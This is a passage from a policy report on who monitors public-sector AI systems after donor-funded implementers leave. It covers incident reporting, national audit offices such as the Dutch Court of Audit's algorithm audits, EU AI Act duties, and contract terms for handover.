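An official who saw only the last column would worry about the safer tool and congratulate the clinics with the dangerous one.

Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate these factors for chatbots and self-harm in the United States. They estimated that conversations in which a chatbot responded badly rose from 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025. But the total number of conversations about self-harm tripled, from 4 million to 12 million, so the share with a bad response fell from 60% to about 33%. The estimates are rough because the researchers applied OpenAI's data to other companies' chatbots, but they show how total harm can grow even as the average conversation becomes safer.

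### A public-health approach

Health officials in an epidemic have a similar problem. Testing is patchy and reports arrive late, so they have to decide what to do without knowing how many people are ill. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes handling AI incidents in the same way. A panel of experts would declare which of six phases a type of incident is in, instead of calculating an exact risk.

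| Phase | Meaning |
|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | Nobody has recorded a case, perhaps because nobody looked. |
| Rare occurrence | Scattered cases appear, few in relation to use. |
| Rapid expansion, unmitigated | Incidents grow faster than use, without effective controls. |
| Endemic, unmitigated | The rate stays high, and controls have not reduced it much. |
| Endemic, mitigated | Cases continue, but controls have made them less frequent and less severe. |
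| Rare, mitigated | Cases are few and mild, and controls work. |

The panel would combine incident records, corrected for late reporting, with estimates of how much people use the technology and how much the media cover it.

Abraham and colleagues first tested whether a statistical model could assign the phases without a panel. They chose self-driving cars because California requires companies testing them to report every collision within ten days and their total mileage every year. Monthly counts in the AI Incident Database correlated only weakly with those in the mandatory reports (0.12, where 1 is a perfect correlation). The two sources gave the same phase in 15% of months, compared with about 10% expected by chance.

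Some of the mismatch arises because the database also included incidents outside California and Teslas under human supervision. Even so, the match is poor for a technology that gets a lot of press. Incident counts for a benefits formula in a small country are unlikely to be more reliable.

The evidence for using experts is thinner. The researchers acted as the panel themselves and identified the main changes in California's self-driving industry from the database and their own knowledge. They also had the collision records, so the test was not blind.

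Unlike researchers who study the whole world, an agency can count its own cases and estimate how many errors go unreported. Suppose reviewers recheck a random 300 of a month's 10,000 decisions and find 9 harmful errors. That suggests about 300 harmful errors in the whole month. If the agency received 6 valid complaints, only about 2% of those errors led to a complaint.

### What happens to one complaint?

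Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters between a harm and a public database. Someone has to notice the harm, recognise that AI was involved, make a record and report it, and then the database has to pick up the report and accept it as within its scope. An invented case from a country without an AI regulator shows how a complaint can get stuck.

A mother takes her feverish son to a public clinic, where an AI triage tool ranks him as routine. They wait four hours and go home with paracetamol. Two days later he is in hospital with severe pneumonia. His mother knows something went wrong, but she complains about the wait because she never saw the screen and may not know that the clinic uses AI.

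The nurse could connect the complaint to the ranking if she remembers it and isn't afraid of being blamed for following it. Otherwise the clinic manager files the complaint under waiting times. The record of the ranking may have disappeared with the implementer's account.

The district health office hears from every clinic, so it is the first body that could link the boy's case to similar ones. It can do so only if the clinics note that the tool was involved. A monthly total of complaints about waiting would hide the pattern. In an article for the Indian website IDR, Avani Kapur and Sidharth Santhosh recommend tracking the type of error and whether it recurs, as well as the number of complaints closed. An incident log of this kind helps officials tell an isolated mistake from a fault in the data or software. The implementer may have been the only one keeping such a log before it left.

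The mother could also go to an ombudsman or a medical council, but either might treat her complaint as one about the nurse. A medical device regulator may not be responsible for the tool, as was the case with AI Consult in Kenya.

The provider may be able to look up the tool's answer, but it won't know that the boy ended up in hospital unless somebody tells it. It could also compare his case with complaints from other countries. To pass the case on, the district office needs to know which company supplies the model, whom to contact there and whether it may share the boy's records. Without the implementer's contacts, most such complaints probably never reach the provider.

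Sidhu and colleagues list this scattered evidence among the open problems in handling AI incidents. More automated alerts would not solve the problem, because someone still has to sort real incidents from false alarms. They also note that AI, unlike other high-risk fields, has no widely used system for recording near misses. If the nurse had overruled the tool and sent the boy straight to a doctor, the clinic would have had a useful warning but no complaint. Few studies look at how to help people without technical knowledge report problems.

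The nurse could bypass all these offices, because the AI Incident Database accepts submissions from the public. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) proposes software that would link her report to similar earlier incidents, but the software could only link reports that had been submitted. If each of the six filters let through half of the cases that reached it, fewer than 2% of all cases would reach a database.

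### People who never complain

A pilot in Hyderabad, in the Indian state of Telangana, shows how hard it is to interpret a lack of complaints. According to a government presentation that Kapur and Santhosh describe, the state removed about 100,000 ration cards in 2016 with the help of Samagra Vedika. About 19,000 people reapplied, and about 14,000 got their cards back after checks. The state reported the remaining 86,000 as a net reduction, with savings of 46 million rupees a month.

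About 81,000 of the people who lost cards did not reapply. Some were surely ineligible, but others may not have known that they could object. After the Supreme Court later ordered checks across the state, officials approved 15,471 (7.5%) of the 205,734 applications processed by July 2022. If the same share of the 81,000 were eligible, the pilot wrongly removed about 6,000 cards in addition to those it restored. The two groups may differ, so this estimate is rough, but counting all 81,000 removals as correct certainly understates the errors.

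### Lessons from drug safety in Africa

Drug safety suggests that a country can set up a reporting system and still receive few reports. Health workers and patients report suspected side effects to a national centre, which can share them with VigiBase, the World Health Organization's global database. In *Pharmacovigilance processes in low- and middle-income countries*, Menang, van Eeuwijk and colleagues (2025) found that the WHO's African Region had supplied 415,688 of VigiBase's 36.5 million reports by October 2023. That is 1.1% of the reports, from a region with about 15% of the world's people. People there may take fewer medicines, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

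Reports of medication errors, such as a wrong dose, are a closer parallel to bad AI advice. African countries submitted only 4,205 in 21 years, 0.4% of the world total, according to *Evaluation of pharmacovigilance systems for reporting medication errors in Africa*. Of these, 3,874 came from Egypt, Morocco and South Africa. Egypt and Morocco had programmes to encourage such reports, so their high numbers probably result more from the programmes than from frequent errors.

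Collecting reports is also easier than using them. Menang and colleagues surveyed 50 people working on drug safety in 34 low- and middle-income countries, mostly in Africa. All 50 said their country had working procedures for collecting reports, but only 14 said it had working procedures for weighing a medicine's benefits against its risks. Half did not know what share of the reports had been analysed. Most safety decisions in these countries followed decisions in richer ones.

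Copying is a reasonable shortcut for a drug because a pill contains the same molecule everywhere, though genes and other local conditions can change its effects. It is much less safe for an AI tool, because a hospital in London would be unlikely to discover that a model misreads the shorthand of clinicians in Nairobi.

Local reports can still lead to discoveries. Eritrea published a warning about involuntary movements in children and young adults taking a malaria treatment, and Uganda published one about high blood sugar in patients taking an HIV drug. Poor countries can evidently run reporting systems, but they need staff to analyse the reports as well as forms to collect them.

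### India's planned incident database

India may show whether a national database can catch failures that the international ones miss. In January 2026, a white paper from the government's Principal Scientific Adviser proposed a national AI incident database covering safety failures and security breaches, according to NewKerala's *India's "Techno-Legal" AI Framework Aims to Balance Innovation and Safety* (2026). Digital Watch's undated article *India unveils AI incident reporting guidelines for critical infrastructure* describes plans for companies, developers and public institutions to report problems in sectors such as telecommunications and power.

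The database does not appear to have opened by early December 2026. Wider AI policy is also running late. On 8 October, a minister promised a consultation paper within a month, but it was still delayed on 6 December, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026).

Narrower reporting routes are taking shape in India. The country's telecoms regulator has proposed that phone companies report serious AI failures, including those in systems they buy from vendors (Hindustan Times, *TRAI wants telcos to report serious AI failures to the regulator*, 2026). Its cybersecurity agency has called for firms to report AI security incidents within six hours and keep logs for 180 days (Business Standard, *Cert-In calls for AI security audits, six-hour incident reporting by firms*, 2026).

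Neither route is much use to a family that loses its ration card because of a false match, which is not a telecoms failure or a cyberattack. Even the 180 days would be too short for many welfare cases, where an appeal can take a year. A national database could fill this gap if district welfare offices can report to it and the government pays people to analyse the reports.

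## Can national audit offices check AI systems?

A national audit office can examine an AI system without waiting for a complaint or a newspaper story. These offices, also called supreme audit institutions, check how governments spend public money and run their services, and they usually report to parliament. A project's evaluators leave when the grant ends, but the audit office will probably still exist in ten years, so it seems a natural choice for checking a system after the team that deployed it has left.

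### What can auditors demand?

The international standard for the independence of audit offices is the Mexico Declaration, which their global association, INTOSAI, adopted in 2007. OECD/IDI's *Strengthening the Independence of Supreme Audit Institutions* (2026) lists its eight principles. They include unrestricted access to information, the freedom to decide what to publish and when, and effective ways to follow up recommendations. (IDI is the INTOSAI Development Initiative, which supports audit offices, especially in developing countries.)

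Auditors can ask a benefits office that uses a fraud-detection model for the contract, the test results, the logs and a sample of case files, but the office can only hand over what it has. National law and the contract determine whether auditors can also demand records from a contractor, and a foreign company that has left the country may not reply.

Audit offices generally cannot order an agency to switch a system off or to repay anyone. They publish findings and recommend changes, then rely on parliament, the press and the agency to act. Some, such as France's Court of Accounts, are courts that can penalise officials for mishandling public money, but fining an official does not restore a pension that was wrongly stopped. An audit can supply the signal and much of the diagnosis, two of the six steps from a fault to its repair, but other people still have to suspend the system, fix it and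 provide redress.

### Using AI to audit and auditing AI

Auditors can use AI in their own work, for example to look for suspicious invoices, or they can audit the AI that other agencies use. Much of the current effort to build their skills is about using AI rather than auditing it.

*The state of artificial intelligence in public audit* (Heyaca and Pallotta, 2026), written for the OECD, draws on consultations with 15 audit institutions in 14 countries and the EU. According to Digital Watch's *OECD finds audit institutions are building AI capacity but struggling to scale*, 87% of them regularly used at least one AI tool, 87% trained staff in AI, 80% had internal guidelines and 67% had a formal AI strategy. Many of the tools were still small or on trial. The main obstacles were fragmented data, too little technical expertise and uneven infrastructure. These figures show that audit offices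 are interested in AI, but an office can meet all four measures without ever having tested a ministry's model.

IDI officially supports both developing tools for auditors and checking the AI that governments use on the public. Its *AI & Tech in Audit* announces a competition for 75 auditors and technology specialists in 15 teams, with support in 2027 for audit offices in developing countries that want to adopt the results. All ten of the competition's tracks are about tools for auditors, such as software that reads scanned hospital records, and none is about checking governments' AI.

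Some of auditors' existing skills carry over to AI systems. An auditor who has built a tool to find suspicious invoices, and then spent a week checking its false alarms, will probably ask better questions about a fraud score. But auditing a benefits fraud model also takes people who know benefits law and can decide a claim correctly.

### An algorithm audit, step by step

Suppose auditors examine a fraud-detection model that a donor-funded team left in a benefits office. Audits vary between countries, but a thorough one would include roughly these steps.

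1. Inventory. The auditors first need to know that the model exists. This is harder than it sounds, even in rich countries. For the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), 70 organisations reported 433 AI systems that they were using or had used, and only 5% of these were in the public register. Estonia had the opposite problem: its official list had 130 AI solutions, but experts thought many of them were not AI at all.

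2. Legal basis. A lawyer checks which law permits the office to score claimants, whether it assessed the effect on their privacy, and whether a score may legally stop a payment. Robodebt would have failed at this step.

3. Data. The auditors find out where the training data came from and how old they are. They also compare the current claim form with the fields the model receives, which would reveal a field that has been blank since somebody redesigned the form.

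4. Performance by group. Qualified people decide a random sample of finished cases again, without seeing the model's score. Suppose they recheck 200 stopped payments and find 10 mistakes, an error rate of 5%. If 40 of the 200 people were seasonal workers, and 6 of the mistakes concerned them, their error rate is 15%, compared with 2.5% for everyone else. With only 40 cases, the true rate for seasonal workers could be anywhere from about 7% to 29%, so the auditors should deliberately sample more of them.

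5. Access controls. The auditors list everyone who can see the data or change the model, and look for accounts that belong to the implementer's former staff. They also check whether the system records each change and who made it.

6. Human review. The auditors watch caseworkers handle flagged claims and count how often they overrule the score. They also check whether caseworkers have enough time and information to disagree with it.

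7. Follow-up. A year or so later, the auditors return to check whether the office did what it promised. They should also ask about the people whose payments it had already stopped.

An ordinary audit team can do much of the work of checking an AI system. Checking the inventory, legal basis and access controls mostly takes lawyers and IT auditors, whom many audit offices already employ. Measuring performance is the expensive part, but it is the only step that directly shows how often the audited office makes the wrong decision.

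### Nine Dutch algorithms

The Netherlands has one of the best-documented series of algorithm audits. The government had no set of basic requirements of its own, so the Netherlands Court of Audit introduced a method in *Understanding algorithms* (2021) and applied it in a 2022 audit. The full audit report, published under the court's Dutch name, Algemene Rekenkamer, covers governance, the model and its data, privacy, IT management and ethics.

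The Netherlands Court of Audit's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) found that three of the nine met all the basic requirements.

| Organisation | What the algorithm did | Result | Main problems named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver testing office | Decided whether people were medically fit to drive | Met requirements | None |
| Judicial collection agency | Matched traffic fines to number plates | Met requirements | None |
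| Benefits intelligence agency | Checked the regularity of benefit payments | Met requirements | None |
| Identity data office | Assessed passport photos | Failed | Could not verify the algorithm's judgements, no agreed division of responsibilities with the supplier |
| Migration directorate | Searched for foreigners already registered | Failed | No agreed division of responsibilities with the supplier |
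| Police | Predicted where and when crime was likely | Failed | No checks for bias |
| Enterprise agency | Helped decide on COVID-19 support for businesses | Failed | Weak IT controls |
| Tax administration's benefits department | Helped award housing benefit | Failed | Weak IT controls |
| Social insurance bank | Assessed state pension applications | Failed | Weak IT controls |

Two of the failures closely resemble a bad handover. The identity data office and the migration directorate had outsourced the development and management of their algorithms without agreeing who was responsible for what. As a result, the identity data office relied on outsiders to judge whether a photo was good enough, which the auditors warned could lead to discrimination. Six of the nine organisations did not know which of their staff had access to the algorithm and its data. If that is normal in the Netherlands,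 a district office that has just inherited a foreign contractor's system is unlikely to know either.

The auditors chose these nine algorithms partly because they had a large effect on people or a high risk of misuse, so the failure rate does not apply to Dutch government algorithms in general. An algorithm failed if its owner did not control the risks well enough, whether or not it had harmed anyone. One that passed could still have made some wrong decisions.

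The auditors also warned that switching off an algorithm has drawbacks. When the social insurance bank stopped using a different algorithm that assessed applications for personal care budgets, its staff had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse.

### Did the Dutch agencies fix the problems?

The junior minister for digital affairs promised action immediately, but the police and the migration service were less cooperative. In its news release, *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022), the court called their response "particularly worrying".

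More than two years later, the Algemene Rekenkamer (2024) rated the migration algorithm's remaining risk as high in a letter to parliament and said that it was auditing the algorithm again. The faults it listed were poor agreements with the supplier, poor monitoring of the supplier, no checks for bias, and inadequate IT management. The algorithm searches for names by sound, so a mistake could presumably mix up two people's files.

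The police crime predictor stayed in use for three and a half years after the audit. The Algorithm Register's *Crime Anticipation System (CAS)* gives 1 December 2025 as the start of the phase-out and attributes the decision to one of the police's own regular evaluations. The justice minister, Van Weel (2026), told parliament that the system had stopped using neighbourhood statistics at the end of 2022. The audit may have contributed to either change, but neither the register entry nor the timing is good evidence that it did.

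The court still audits algorithms. In *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025), a letter to parliament, the junior minister F.Z. Szabó reported that the court examines three a year as part of its annual audit. At that pace, checking all 433 systems in the 2024 inventory would take 144 years, or 89 without the 167 experimental ones. These figures somewhat overstate the problem, because the inventory includes systems no longer in use and presumably many harmless ones. But an agency with a risky system could easily wait a decade for an audit.

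*Verantwoordingsonderzoek JenV*, the Algemene Rekenkamer's audit of the justice ministry for 2025, checked 48 risks in iTrechter, software the police use to analyse data from number-plate cameras and pick out suspicious cars on motorways. The police controlled most of the risks fully or partly. A prosecutor has to approve each search profile, and every profile expires within a year. Expiry dates would suit systems whose deploying team has left, because somebody would have to make a case for continuing to use them.

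However, the police team did not record what its alerts led to, so nobody could tell how many of them officers had followed up, or how many of those had produced a result. The police had also skipped a legally required privacy assessment. They had been trying for five years to replace the ageing software, which the auditors warned could break down beyond repair.

### Twelve governments answer a questionnaire

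The largest recent comparison, EUROSAI's *Parallel Audit on AI* (2026), covers governments' readiness for AI. Audit offices in 12 countries, including Albania and Switzerland, worked from a shared list of 92 questions between May 2024 and December 2025. Israel's audit office coordinated the work. The results are largely governments' own answers. They often cover only six to ten countries, so one country can change a percentage by more than ten points.

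Staff shortages were the most widespread problem. Every country that answered reported having too few AI experts, and 78% reported having too few researchers. All the countries had a body responsible for overseeing AI rules, but only about half had published guidelines for it to apply. Every country that answered also had a policy on sharing data between ministries, but of those asked about obstacles, 75% named legal and governance constraints and 63% named incompatible systems or unready data. These obstacles also affect auditors, who often have to combine records from several ministries to find out what happened to one family.

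The answers on results were less convincing. Seven of nine governments said that AI had raised productivity, but only 44% had any mechanism for evaluating their AI projects. Of the six governments that described their performance indicators, five measured productivity or workload and two measured accuracy. An office that processed twice as many claims but made twice as many mistakes would still do well on productivity. Similarly, Digital Watch's *OECD says governments need stronger delivery capacity for digital transformation* reports the OECD's finding that only 28% of its members systematically assess the effects of government AI.

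Governments can also be slow to act on audits. The National Audit Office of Lithuania's *International audit* (2026) summarises the office's domestic audit of AI, in which most institutions had not identified AI-related threats or assessed the impact of their systems. The government has already begun staff training, but it has scheduled some other remedies for 2028–2030, by which time a commercial model could have several successors.

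### Independence and skills in poorer countries

An audit office needs money, staff and access to records, and many offices control none of these. According to OECD/IDI, 74% of audit offices must submit their budgets through the finance ministry, which is one of the bodies they audit. At least 40% reported major interference in how they spent their budgets. In a 2021 World Bank assessment, only 22 of 118 countries fully met the criteria for letting auditors manage their own staffing. An office that cannot set its own salaries will struggle to hire data scientists or keep those it trains.

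Audit offices' access to information has worsened. In 2017, 70% said they had full access to the information they needed, but by 2023 fewer than half did (the OECD/IDI report gives both 44% and 46%). About 14% had no freedom to publish their reports. These figures are global, and the problems are not limited to poor countries. Half of the 18 cases that IDI opened between 2018 and 2025 to help audit offices under threat were in the European region, though European offices may also be more willing to ask for help.

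Kenya's Auditor-General, Nancy Gathungu, audited the 104.8-billion-shilling (about $800 million) digital platform behind the country's public health insurance. Her findings about who owns the platform and who may modify it were important, and they probably required lawyers and accountants rather than machine-learning specialists. But they did not cover the accuracy of the insurance means test, which journalists had to rebuild in order to check.

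### Auditors come back, but they come late

Audit offices have the advantage of being permanent, so they can keep returning to a problem that an agency would rather forget. An agency that expects the same questions in next year's audit has a reason to keep working on redress. The Netherlands Court of Audit has done this with criminal convictions registered under the wrong name, a fault that does not involve AI. Officials had found 867 such cases. In three of the 19 most serious cases, they found that the offender had not served the sentence. Some innocent people had been jailed under a wrong name. In its audit for 2025, the court downgraded the problem from a "serious shortcoming" to a "shortcoming" because the minister had made progress. It kept the case open because nobody knew the total number of errors and officials had not resolved the known ones.

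The timing of audits is much worse for catching a fault early. DutchNews.nl (2026) reported in February that government inspectors had found serious errors in a system that the probation service uses about 44,000 times a year to predict reoffending. The formulas for convicted people and suspects had been swapped since 2018, and the system relied on old data about Swedish prisoners. Judges used the resulting reports when deciding on sentences and early release. The Court of Audit had been auditing algorithms for about five years by then, but it was an inspectorate that exposed the errors, roughly eight years after the swap. Running a few known cases through both formulas should have been enough to reveal the swap.

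An audit after handover can easily come after evidence has been lost. If the implementer leaves in June, false fraud flags begin in September, and the audit office schedules the system for the following year, the logs may be gone by the time auditors arrive. They can still recheck decisions from the paper files, but they may not be able to tell which version of the model produced a score. The 2022 Dutch audit recommended written agreements with outside suppliers and continuous monitoring of compliance. An agreement with a departing implementer should cover the logs and auditors' access to them, and both sides have to sign it while the implementer still wants something from the agency.

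Auditors can help earlier by publishing the questions they will ask. The UK's National Audit Office issued a guide to overseeing AI in May 2026. Digital Watch's *UK NAO guide sets AI oversight questions for public bodies* reports that the guide covers bias testing, human oversight, clear accountability, and the need to plan for overreliance on automation and the loss of institutional knowledge. An agency could go through such questions before it accepts a system. But if auditors get too involved in designing the checks, they will later have to judge their own work, so they should probably leave the monitoring to the agency.

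### Form without function

A country can also set up an impressive AI auditing system that finds very little. In *Building State Capability* (2017), the development scholars Matt Andrews, Lant Pritchett and Michael Woolcock argue that governments often copy the visible features of successful institutions, such as a law, a new unit or an official strategy, without gaining the ability to do the work. They call this "isomorphic mimicry". Donors encourage it because it is easier to confirm that a unit exists than that it works. An organisation that does this keeps its funding and reputation, so it has little reason to improve.

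They also warn against giving a new organisation more work than it can yet handle. An audit office with one IT auditor and a Dutch-style checklist of 48 risks may tick the boxes from the agency's own documents. The agency could then point to a clean audit when people complain, much as the Australian government used the Ombudsman's report to defend Robodebt.

The European figures fit this argument but do not prove it. A country with an oversight body and no guidelines may be copying the form of oversight without the substance, or it may have started with the easier part. Formal rules can also be useful in themselves. The Dutch auditors wrote their requirements a year before they tested the nine algorithms, and without those requirements they would have had little to test against. In OECD/IDI's survey of 50 audit offices, 42% of the factors that the offices said strengthened their independence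 were legal and 58% were informal, such as trust and professional norms, which suggests that both kinds matter.

Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock recommend starting with a specific local problem and trying small solutions. An audit office without data scientists could do this by choosing fifty refused claims at random and asking experienced caseworkers from another district to decide them again. State auditors in Michigan checked only 25 cases and found that most of the fraud penalties in them were missing or wrong. If the agency cannot produce the fifty files because the implementer took them, the auditors should publish that fact.

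## Who must monitor once the implementer has left?

Auditors who ask an agency for case files may find that nobody had a duty to keep them. AI laws now assign some monitoring and record-keeping duties to the provider and others to the agency, but they contain little about implementers who leave, so much depends on the contract.

### What does the EU require, and from when?

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest rules for "high-risk" systems, which include software that helps decide who gets public benefits. In 2026 a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed many of these rules. The table follows the Act's amended text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. Where the AI is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, the last two dates move to 2 August 2028.

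| Article | Who | Main duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its life | 2 August 2026 |
| 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents, investigate them and take corrective action | 2 August 2026 |
| 26 | Agency | Monitor the system, keep logs and suspend use if it poses a risk | 2 December 2027 |
| 18 | Provider | Keep the technical documents for ten years | 2 December 2027 |

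The first two dates may have little effect before December 2027, because the rules for classifying a system as high-risk do not apply until then and a provider can argue that Articles 72 and 73 do not yet cover its product. If a public body is already using a high-risk system when those rules start, the provider and the agency have until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless somebody significantly changes the design first. An implementer who left in the summer of 2027 would have been gone for three years by then.

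One reason for the delay is that the technical standards are late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that the European standards bodies had published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and that the rest were still under development.

Once the duties apply, the provider and the agency will depend on each other. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72* requires the provider to collect performance data "actively and systematically", but describes these as data that deployers "may" provide. The Service Desk's *Article 26* requires the agency to inform the provider "where relevant". A benefits office could easily conclude that its lost appeals are not relevant, and the provider would then know how many claims the model scored but not how many it got wrong.

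The agency must also assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it, and tell members of the public when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them. It must keep the logs for at least six months, but only "to the extent such logs are under their control". If the logs were in the implementer's cloud account, an agency that lost them at handover may not have broken this rule.

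When the agency identifies a serious incident, it must immediately tell the provider and then the authorities. *Article 73* of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires the provider to report within 15 days of learning about the incident, or within 10 days if somebody died. The provider must then investigate, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could obscure the cause.

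If the agency cannot reach the provider, the reporting rules apply to the agency instead. The European Commission's draft guidance treats a provider as unreachable after 24 hours without an answer, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025). Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still listed the guidance as a draft after the Omnibus. A clinic whose provider had gone bankrupt would have to report a death itself, and perhaps investigate it too, without access to the model.

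artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 18* covers part of this problem. Each EU country has to decide how the technical documents will remain available if a provider based there closes. But the documents are for the national authorities, not for the agency, and they do not include the logs of individual cases. The authorities might still have a full description of the model when nobody has a list of the people it refused.

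The Act has no separate category for implementers. An implementer that supplies the system under its own name is the provider and has a provider's duties. A consultancy that installs someone else's product may have none of the duties in the table.

According to Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, an agency can also become the provider if it substantially modifies the system. Unless the original provider had clearly ruled out high-risk uses, it must then supply technical documents, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. An agency would want this help at any handover, but under this rule it gets that help only by taking on all the provider's legal obligations.

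### Rules in the United States, Australia and Kenya

The US rules are simpler because they put the duty on the agency, whoever built the system. Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025, covers federal AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. According to the National Law Review's summary, the required practices include testing before deployment, human oversight, continuous monitoring and a way to appeal. Agencies must also have a plan to suspend a system that performs badly until they have fixed it, and they must stop using it if they cannot reduce the risk properly.

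Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to meet the requirements or stop using the system. FedScoop asked 28 of them what they had done. Some had complied, others had reclassified systems or still had work to finish, and a few appeared to have missed the deadline entirely. Reclassifying a system can correct a real mistake, but it is also the easiest way to avoid monitoring it, and outsiders will find it hard to tell which has happened.

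Australia's technical standard for government AI is more specific about what to measure. *Statement 38* has twelve criteria for monitoring after deployment, including drift, error rates, security and cost. Agencies must look for unintended consequences, for example by checking whether some groups are missing from the data because they do not use the system. They must also monitor how staff work with it. The standard notes that surveys cost little but that watching people use the system may reveal more. Penda discovered this way that its alerts were arriving too late. A district office with one IT officer could not meet all twelve criteria and would have to choose which to prioritise.

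Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019 works mainly through individual complaints. If an organisation makes a purely automated decision that significantly affects someone, it must tell that person in writing, and they can ask for a fresh decision. This would help a family that knows its premium is wrong, but it would not make anyone look for the families who never ask. The rule may also not apply if a nurse glances at an AI ranking before deciding, because the decision is then no longer purely automated. Kenya's medical device regulator did not cover Penda's tool either, so for a similar tool in a public clinic, the contract might be the only document that requires anybody to check the advice.

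### What should the contract include?

Whether an agency can monitor a system on its own depends largely on seven terms. Most of them would have helped in at least one of the earlier cases.

| Term | What the agency needs | A problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Logs and data | Ownership, with readable copies on a server the agency controls | Babyl's patient records were with a company whose parent had collapsed. |
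| Administrator access | Top-level accounts for its own staff from the first day | Ghana's health minister complained that hosting in India limited the state's access. |
| Right to change or replace | Permission to hire another firm or switch to another model | Kenya's health agencies may not modify their own insurance platform. |
| Code in escrow | A third party that holds the code and releases it if support ends | Tanzania's ministry could not repair software whose code a firm controlled. |
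| Notice of model changes | Written warning to a shared mailbox, with time to retest | An update to TB software can make the old threshold unsuitable. |
| Funded support period | Named engineers with a paid duty to help after the exit | Tanzania's contractor waited for somebody to pay for repairs. |
| Handover test | Proof that its staff can run the system alone | Mozambique's ministry found out what it could not do after its developer had gone home. |

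An escrow deposit is useful only if an engineer from outside the project can rebuild the system from it, so it should include the settings, thresholds, prompts and test cases as well as the code. Such an engineer should try the rebuild at least once. Even then, escrow does not help much if the system sends its questions to a commercial model, because the provider will not deposit the model. An open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, avoids this problem. The agency can keep the same version for as long as it likes, but it has to pay for the computers and cannot expect anyone to improve the model.

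A small agency is unlikely to change how much notice OpenAI or Microsoft gives before retiring a model, but it can require the implementer to handle the first replacement. Since Microsoft normally retires a model 18 months after launch, a two-year support period would usually include at least one replacement. The agency's staff could then watch the implementer retest the system and choose a new threshold before having to do both themselves.

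The parties also need to record what normal performance looks like. Chakraborty (2026), in *Beyond the Questionnaire*, compared four frameworks that guide British departments, including the EU's Act. He found that they agree closely on checks before launch, but three of the four cover this step only briefly. In his example, a department uses AI to send incoming letters to the right staff. During the first weeks of live use, the department records what kinds of letters arrive, how accurately and quickly the system routes them, and whether it treats groups differently. The department then sets alert thresholds, and the project team formally signs the system over to the people who will run it.

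The proposal is sensible, though Chakraborty has yet to evaluate it in practice. The first weeks may be a poor guide to what follows, and in a donor-funded project the implementer's coaches are still in the building then. The agency should take a second baseline after the coaches have stepped back, or it will be comparing its ordinary service with one that had extra staff.

The handover test could do this at the same time. For one month, the implementer's engineers stay available but do nothing unless the agency asks, and both sides write down every request for help. The agency's staff then have to:

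- find the log for a particular case and explain what the system did
- rerun the stored test cases and compare the results with the last set
- find a fault that the implementer has planted in a copy of the system, such as a blank field, and list the claims it affected
- switch the live system off, work for a day under the fallback procedure and switch it on again
- close every account belonging to the implementer and check that alerts still arrive.

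The planted fault is probably the most informative task, because staff must notice a problem nobody has told them about. The test should happen at least six months before the money ends, and the funder should withhold part of the implementer's fee until the agency passes. If the test is held in the last week, the agency will almost certainly pass, since nobody will have the time or money to deal with a failure.

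### Who can switch the system off?

Laws and contracts can give an agency the right to stop a system without making it likely that anyone will. The privacy association IAPP says companies often offer an organisational chart as proof of human oversight. It wants to see a named reviewer, the authority to decide, a trigger for intervening, a way to escalate the problem, and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally.

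A public agency should also name a deputy, since the named person will sometimes be on leave, and make sure they have a working password. It could also make the system easier to stop than to restart. For example, it might let a district manager suspend the system for two weeks without asking anyone, but require a senior official to explain in writing what has changed before it is restarted. Managers will sometimes suspend a system that works well, and in a busy clinic two weeks without it could harm patients. But if managers need permission from the capital to act on a suspicion, they may not act at all.

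The agency also has to pay for the fallback procedure. Suppose a system sorts 10,000 claims a month, and each claim takes staff six minutes longer without it. Switching it off adds 1,000 hours of work a month, or about six full-time jobs. If the office cut those posts when it adopted the system, a backlog will form within days. EU law requires agencies to suspend a risky system but does not fund the extra work. An agency needs a reserve for overtime, or staff who can move over from other work, and it should practise the procedure while people still remember how to do it.

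Expected savings can be just as much of an obstacle to stopping a bad system, as they were with Robodebt. A finance ministry would make stopping one easier by waiting to book the savings until somebody has checked a sample of the decisions.

### Leaving it to the agency

Five main candidates could do the monitoring itself, and they can be combined. The agency is the natural first choice because it answers for the decisions, has the case files, and is the only party that can both stop the system and repay people. It will also still be there in ten years. A local reviewer costs far less than a visiting consultant, and personal data can stay in the country.

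However, many agencies do not have the staff to monitor their systems. Robodebt shows that even an agency with plenty of staff may not want to know what monitoring would find, particularly if the system saves it money or its managers chose the system.

The work that needs local knowledge is mostly not technical, so lack of capacity is a weaker objection than it seems. An experienced caseworker can reassess a claim without knowing how the model works, and a small team can do this for a sample of cases. The conflict of interest is harder to remove, but the reviewers could reduce it by reporting to somebody outside the programme, such as the agency's internal auditor, and by setting a fixed date to publish the error rate they find, whether or not managers approve. National auditors could then check the reviewers' work every few years instead of starting from scratch.

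### Remote monitoring by the provider

A provider can monitor a hundred agencies for little more than it costs to monitor ten. It has the engineers and knows when the model is about to change. If clinics in Zambia report a fault, it can warn clinics in Malawi that use the same version. Unlike an implementer on a fixed grant, a provider that sells subscriptions also has a reason to stay in contact.

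The consultancy Palladium makes a commercial argument of this kind. *After the Donor Era*, by two of its staff (Nerad and Berihun, 2026), says that many donor-funded systems "were not designed for long-term country ownership" and that countries often used systems without owning them. Palladium has moved from building separate systems for individual donors to products that many countries can adopt, and says it takes on more of the upfront financial risk. Its account of the problem matches the older cases in Tanzania and Mozambique, but Palladium sells the products it presents as the solution.

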